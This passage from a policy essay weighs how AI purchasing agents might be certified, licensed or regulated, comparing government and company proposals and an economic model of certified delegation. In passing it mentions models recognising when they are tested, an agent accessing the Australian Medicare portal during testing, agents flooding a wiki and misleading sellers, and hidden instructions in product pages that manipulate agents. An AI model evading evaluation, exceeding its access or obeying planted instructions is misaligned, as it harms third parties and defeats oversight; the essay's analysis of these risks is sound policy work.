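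The AI Act requires some biometric systems to pass an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. BSI does not yet have that designation under the Act, so it cannot issue the formal approval and offers the first scheme as a pilot to help developers prepare. Developers have some time, because the EU has postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027. DEKRA, a German testing company, received accreditation from the Dutch authorities in March for the same kinds of system, but has not announced a designation.

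The purchasing agent falls outside the first scheme. The second could establish that the agent answers questions accurately, which is useful but is little evidence of what it buys or how many sellers it disturbs. The third fits best because it assesses one product's risks. A mark of trust from BSI, a national standards body, would probably impress customers more than anything AIUC could issue. But a seller would need to know whether BSI had counted harm to sellers among those risks, and she couldn't learn that from the mark alone.

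### A certifier for the purchasing agent

The best arrangement for the purchasing agent would prevent the applicant's money from influencing the choice of tester. The applicant would pay a fee to a public authority, which would assign an accredited tester from a list and receive the report directly. The tester would supply the expertise, and the authority would have the legal power to demand logs and would sign or refuse the certificate. Sellers' organisations could help choose the test scenarios, as they know best how buyers waste sellers' time.

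Suppose the assessment and a year of retests cost 200,000 euros. A company that handles 12 million tasks a year would pay less than 2 cents a task. A small competitor with 120,000 tasks would pay about 1.67 euros, perhaps more than it earns on each. Desai argues more generally that assurance has to remain practical for smaller developers. The authority could charge by volume, or offer small companies a cheaper assessment if they operate under a tight cap.

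This arrangement would avoid the mistake made at Boeing, where the applicant paid the employees who made findings for the FAA. But an authority with few specialists might sign whatever the testers sent it, leaving the testers to decide in practice which agents are certified. The authority should therefore repeat a sample of the tests itself, including some on agents that passed easily.

Until such an authority exists, a marketplace could do part of the job. It sees both sides of every conversation on its site, receives sellers' complaints and can block an agent within minutes, which is more power than any private auditor has. It could require a certificate from AIUC or BSI and add its own limits on messages and reservations. But it earns money from sales, so it would have a reason to be too lenient with agents that bring in buyers. If it offers its own shopping agent, it would also have a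 reason to be too strict with competing agents.

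## Whether certification should be compulsory

Refusing to certify the purchasing agent protects nobody if the company can launch it anyway. Under compulsory certification, the law forbids releasing an agent until an authorised body has approved it, as it already does for airliners. In 2026 governments and AI companies proposed several schemes for agents and the models behind them. The schemes differ mainly in how much they require before release.

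### The argument for approval before release

The argument for compulsory certification depends on four premises: other users cannot protect themselves, some harms are irreversible or too large to compensate, developers have too little reason to prevent those harms, and a certifier can tell safe agents from unsafe ones.

A private seller never chose the agent and may not know that software is writing to her. Opponents of compulsory certification can reply that her marketplace will protect her by blocking agents that misbehave. This may work on a large marketplace with engineers and a complaints department, but the German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with posts had only a moderator to clean up. Even a large marketplace may not be free to keep an agent out. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that an American appeals court lifted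 a preliminary injunction Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. On the record before it, the court held that, under the federal computer misuse law, the customer directing the agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes obligations for four kinds of risk that it considers severe and hard to reverse: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the others worse. The purchasing agent's usual harms are far smaller, but the courts are poorly suited to handling them, because hardly anyone sues over 200 euros and a court cannot undo the disclosure of a seller's address to a stranger.

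Compensation also fails when the company cannot pay. Suppose a start-up worth 2 million euros has a 1% chance each year of causing 50 million euros of damage. The expected damage is 500,000 euros a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 20,000 euros a year. It would save money by not spending 100,000 euros a year on a safeguard that removed the danger. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the insurer examined the agent and based the premium on its risk.

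Larger companies have reasons to be careful, because they can lose customers after an incident. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company also argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. That is a reason to bind all labs by the same rule. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argues on OpenAI's behalf that voluntary commitments are no longer enough.

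The premise about certifiers is the weakest of the four. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of how Mythos 5 would behave, and many models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. But a certifier can make some mistakes, as long as its refusals do more good than harm.

Suppose 100 agents apply and ten are dangerous. The certifier catches seven of the ten and wrongly refuses nine of the 90 safe ones. That leaves 84 agents on the market, of which three are dangerous, so the dangerous share falls from 10% to about 3.6%. Compulsory certification is worthwhile if keeping out seven dangerous agents matters more than losing nine safe ones. It probably does for agents that can move money out of thousands of accounts, but probably doesn't for agents that recommend films.

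### The case against compulsion

A certificate can make people careless. Suppose certification stops seven of ten dangerous agents. If marketplaces then stop checking certified agents, and each of the remaining three does four times as much harm as a result, those three do more damage than all ten did before. Marketplaces therefore need to keep their own limits. The law can also leave companies open to lawsuits after they pass certification, as Anthropic recommends for its own scheme.

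Approval also takes time. The White House originally planned to ask for 90 days to review advanced models, but cut this to 30 after concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Delay can hurt other users as well as the company. If an update would cut the purchasing agent's serious harms from ten a month to five, about 15 more people would be harmed during a 90-day wait for approval.

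A deadline limits the delay, but somebody has to decide what happens when the authority misses it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would let the developer release its model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup* points out that the requirement would then bind developers only to the extent that the agency can keep up. A government that wanted weaker oversight could cut the agency's budget. If developers instead had to wait for the authority's answer, an understaffed office could block good agents indefinitely.

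Large companies can afford approval more easily than small ones. Critics close to the White House say big AI companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller rivals' costs, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane replies that the requirements should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems. Anthropic suggests covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research.

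These limits would answer the critics but exempt most companies that build agents. The purchasing agent's company rents its model and earns far less than 500 million dollars. It could send a million agents a month to deal with strangers without being covered by either company's proposal.

Legislators could also write the wrong standard into law. Anthropic expects that training a dangerous model may take less computing in future. Its own threshold would then miss some of the models it was meant to catch. Some important terms are also not yet clearly defined. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that American officials still have no settled definition of a reportable "critical" cyber incident, four years after Congress passed a law requiring such reports. It also warns Congress against overriding state AI laws before the federal tests that would replace them exist. A law can avoid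 some of these problems by stating the duty and leaving an agency to revise the tests, though that gives the agency more power.

Nobody could approve every agent individually. Suppose developers and users create 100,000 new agents a year and each assessment takes one examiner ten working days. At 220 working days a year, the work would require more than 4,500 examiners, not counting reassessments after updates. If the law covered only the 500 agents with the most dangerous powers, 23 examiners could do the work. The White House science office also objected to overseeing all new models, writing in a post quoted in News Times' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) that this would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

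The objection about numbers rules out requiring certification for every agent, but not for some agents. A selective requirement also burdens small firms less, as long as it depends on what an agent can do to strangers and at what volume. A threshold based on the developer's revenue would protect small firms too, but it would exempt any dangerous agents they build.

### What the alternatives prevent

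Several other measures could protect people from agents without approval in advance.

| Measure | What it can stop beforehand | What it deals with only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory certification | The release of agents that fail | Harm that the tests missed |
| Liability | Harm that a company expects to pay for | Losses for which a victim can find and sue the operator |
| Registration | Very little by itself | Complaints, because it connects an agent to a person |
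| Identity and permission checks | Actions beyond the agent's authority | Misuse of authority that the agent really has |
| Rules on conduct | Harm by companies that obey them | Breaches, usually through fines |
| Incident reporting | Repeats of a failure that someone has noticed | The first occurrence |

Identity and permission checks are the most underrated of these. A payment service that requires proof of the customer's authority can refuse an unauthorized payment before money moves, even if no one has examined the agent. But the check cannot detect when an agent with valid authority is misleading the seller.

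The value of incident reporting depends on what counts as an incident. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the government. Its definition covers stolen models, catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and certain kinds of deception against the developer. It would probably not cover an agent reading files on the Australian Medicare portal, since nobody was hurt. Lehane proposes prompt written notice to any organisation whose security controls a model bypasses during development or evaluation, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This comes closer to covering the Medicare case, though OpenAI could still have argued that an entry point without a login had no controls to bypass. A duty to report any unauthorised access or change to someone else's system, however minor, would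 mostly avoid that argument.

Liability and reporting also help each other. A seller can sue only if she knows whose agent misled her. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason not to report the incident unless the penalty for not reporting is higher than the cost of the lawsuit.

### Laws, proposals and voluntary practice

| Measure | Status | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force, but developers take part voluntarily | The government may test advanced models for cyber capabilities |
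| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | Compulsory testing, with the decision left to the developer |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Compulsory testing, with several options for blocking dangerous models |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Rules for the organisations that assess or audit AI |
| Australia's AI standards | Government proposal | Duties to manage risks and allow independent evaluation |
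| Article 26 of the EU's Digital Fairness Act | European Commission proposal | Companies must build in choices about confirmation |
| Estonia's agent code | Draft | A person could register one agent |

None of these would require an outside body to approve the purchasing agent before release.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. An official said in August that the detailed framework was final but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes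 AI framework, official says*.

The executive order states that nothing in its section on new models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for them. According to sources cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), an official on the president's economic council had pushed for this kind of wording, while others wanted the framework to be compulsory. The clause limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting one official both set the standard and judge models by it, and proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors.

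Another section directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including through agents. Prosecution punishes harm after it happens, and it is better suited to a thief who sends an agent to rob a bank than to a company whose agent breaks in without being told to.

OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Its June 2026 blueprint would require the most capable models to be tested before public release by CAISI, a federal centre that evaluates AI models, once the centre has the staff and skills. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. Under the definitions used here, this is compulsory testing without certification, because no one would determine that the model had met a requirement. OpenAI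 has also said the international standards it wants would not automatically create licensing or pre-release review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

Anthropic's plan goes further and would let an agency act if a developer skipped its evaluation, hired an unsuitable evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further covered models, and limits on models already in use. To restrain the agency, legislators could require it to go to court and forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the plan to the FAA's regime, but the FAA must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers, whereas under these options a developer could release a model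 unless the agency found a violation.

California now has some of the rules for auditors that other governments lack. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A law requiring certification could use the independent assessors that SB 813 provides for.

The Medicare incident led Australia's government to propose an AI safety regulator. iTnews reports that frontier AI companies that want to operate there would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, disclose rogue behaviour quickly and keep security controls at every stage of development. The regulator could impose significant penalties. Requiring security controls during development may be the most useful requirement, because the Medicare agent was in an internal test. The government has also ordered a check of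 its own systems for weaknesses that agents could exploit.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, dated 11 November 2026, comes closest to addressing purchasing agents directly. According to William Fry, Article 26 would make consumers choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract an agent proposes, only some of them, or none. A customer could, for example, set a limit of 100 euros and change it at any time. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the customer had chosen. An agent whose provider earns a commission on a washing machine would therefore have to ask before buying it, even if the customer would let a subscription-funded agent buy it without confirmation.

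The article protects customers but does little for sellers. William Fry adds that the proposed ban on manipulative interfaces does not mention merchants who manipulate the agent itself, for example with instructions hidden in a product page. National law would still determine who pays when an agent misreads its instructions. If the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the rules would apply a year after it enters into force.

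Estonia's government has drafted a plan for an "agent code", which would link an agent to a person in a shared register so that authorities could check whom it represents. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the original version covered companies and allowed several agents per person. The plan would now start with one agent per individual. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, called the draft contradictory and potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure and that agents also need strong authentication and a way to sign. Giving broad authority to an agent with weaker security than the user's ID card could make the whole system less secure. By the deadline, only the State Chancellery had approved the draft.

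British regulators are at an earlier stage. The DRCF, a forum of the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, published *The Future of Agentic AI* to encourage debate about agents, and the paper imposes no duties.

### Access in return for certification

A government could also make certification valuable without making it compulsory. *Delegation Rights* compares three regimes in an economic model where a user authorises an agent to act through her account on a platform. Under platform control, the platform may exclude any agent. Under user control, the user has a protected right to send one. Under "certified delegation", the platform may refuse uncertified agents but must admit certified ones, and cannot refuse these merely because they are software.

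In the model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform each first invest in the relationship. The user sets up her preferences, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform builds defences such as fraud detection. By assumption, contracts cannot settle these investments in advance, so the parties bargain over the gains afterwards. They divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

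An invented example shows how the right to refuse affects investment. Suppose the user, the provider and the platform together produce gains of 90, and the platform can shut the agent out, so no smaller group produces anything. The Shapley value gives each party 30. If the law protects the agent's access, the user and provider might produce 60 without the platform's cooperation. The Shapley value then gives them 40 each and the platform 10.

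Now suppose the provider could spend 12 on an improvement that adds 30 to the gains, with or without the platform's cooperation. Under platform control, the provider would receive a third of the increase, or 10, so it would not invest. With protected access, it would receive 15 and would invest. Economists call the problem under platform control hold-up, because the platform can take part of the return on an investment the provider has already made.

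User control solves hold-up but does not protect other people. Suppose a safeguard costs the provider 8 and spares private sellers 20 in losses. The sellers have no part in the bargain, so the provider gains nothing from the safeguard and does not buy it. If certification requires the safeguard, the provider of the improved agent has reason to buy it, because the provider receives 55 with a certificate and 40 without one, and the gain of 15 exceeds the cost of 8.

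In the paper, certified delegation can lose less value than either full user control or full platform control. The paper's simulations use chosen values, so they do not estimate the effects in any real dispute. User control does better when most of the value comes from the user and the agent, while platform control does better when privacy, identity or harm to third parties matters most. The protected right would never cover an agent that exceeds the user's own permissions, evades security checks or ignores limits on how often it may send requests.

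The scheme works only if certifiers can verify its requirements and platforms can recognise agents. If an uncertified agent can pass for a person, the platform cannot refuse it, and the provider has little reason to pay for a certificate. Although certification would be voluntary, the scheme still needs a law requiring platforms to admit certified agents. The EU's proposal contains no such duty, as William Fry points out. A lenient certifier would also do more damage than usual, because platforms could not turn away the agents it had approved.

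For the purchasing agent, legislators could combine this scheme with a narrow requirement. Below 10,000 tasks a month, say, the company could operate the agent without a certificate, but any marketplace could refuse it. Above that volume, the company would need approval for the agent's payment limits and handling of personal data. The agent's conversations with sellers are harder to certify, so legislators would have to rely mainly on rules on conduct, compulsory incident reports and the marketplace's own limits. The law would have to count the tasks of all the company's agents together, or the company could avoid the requirement by splitting its service among agents that each stay below the threshold.
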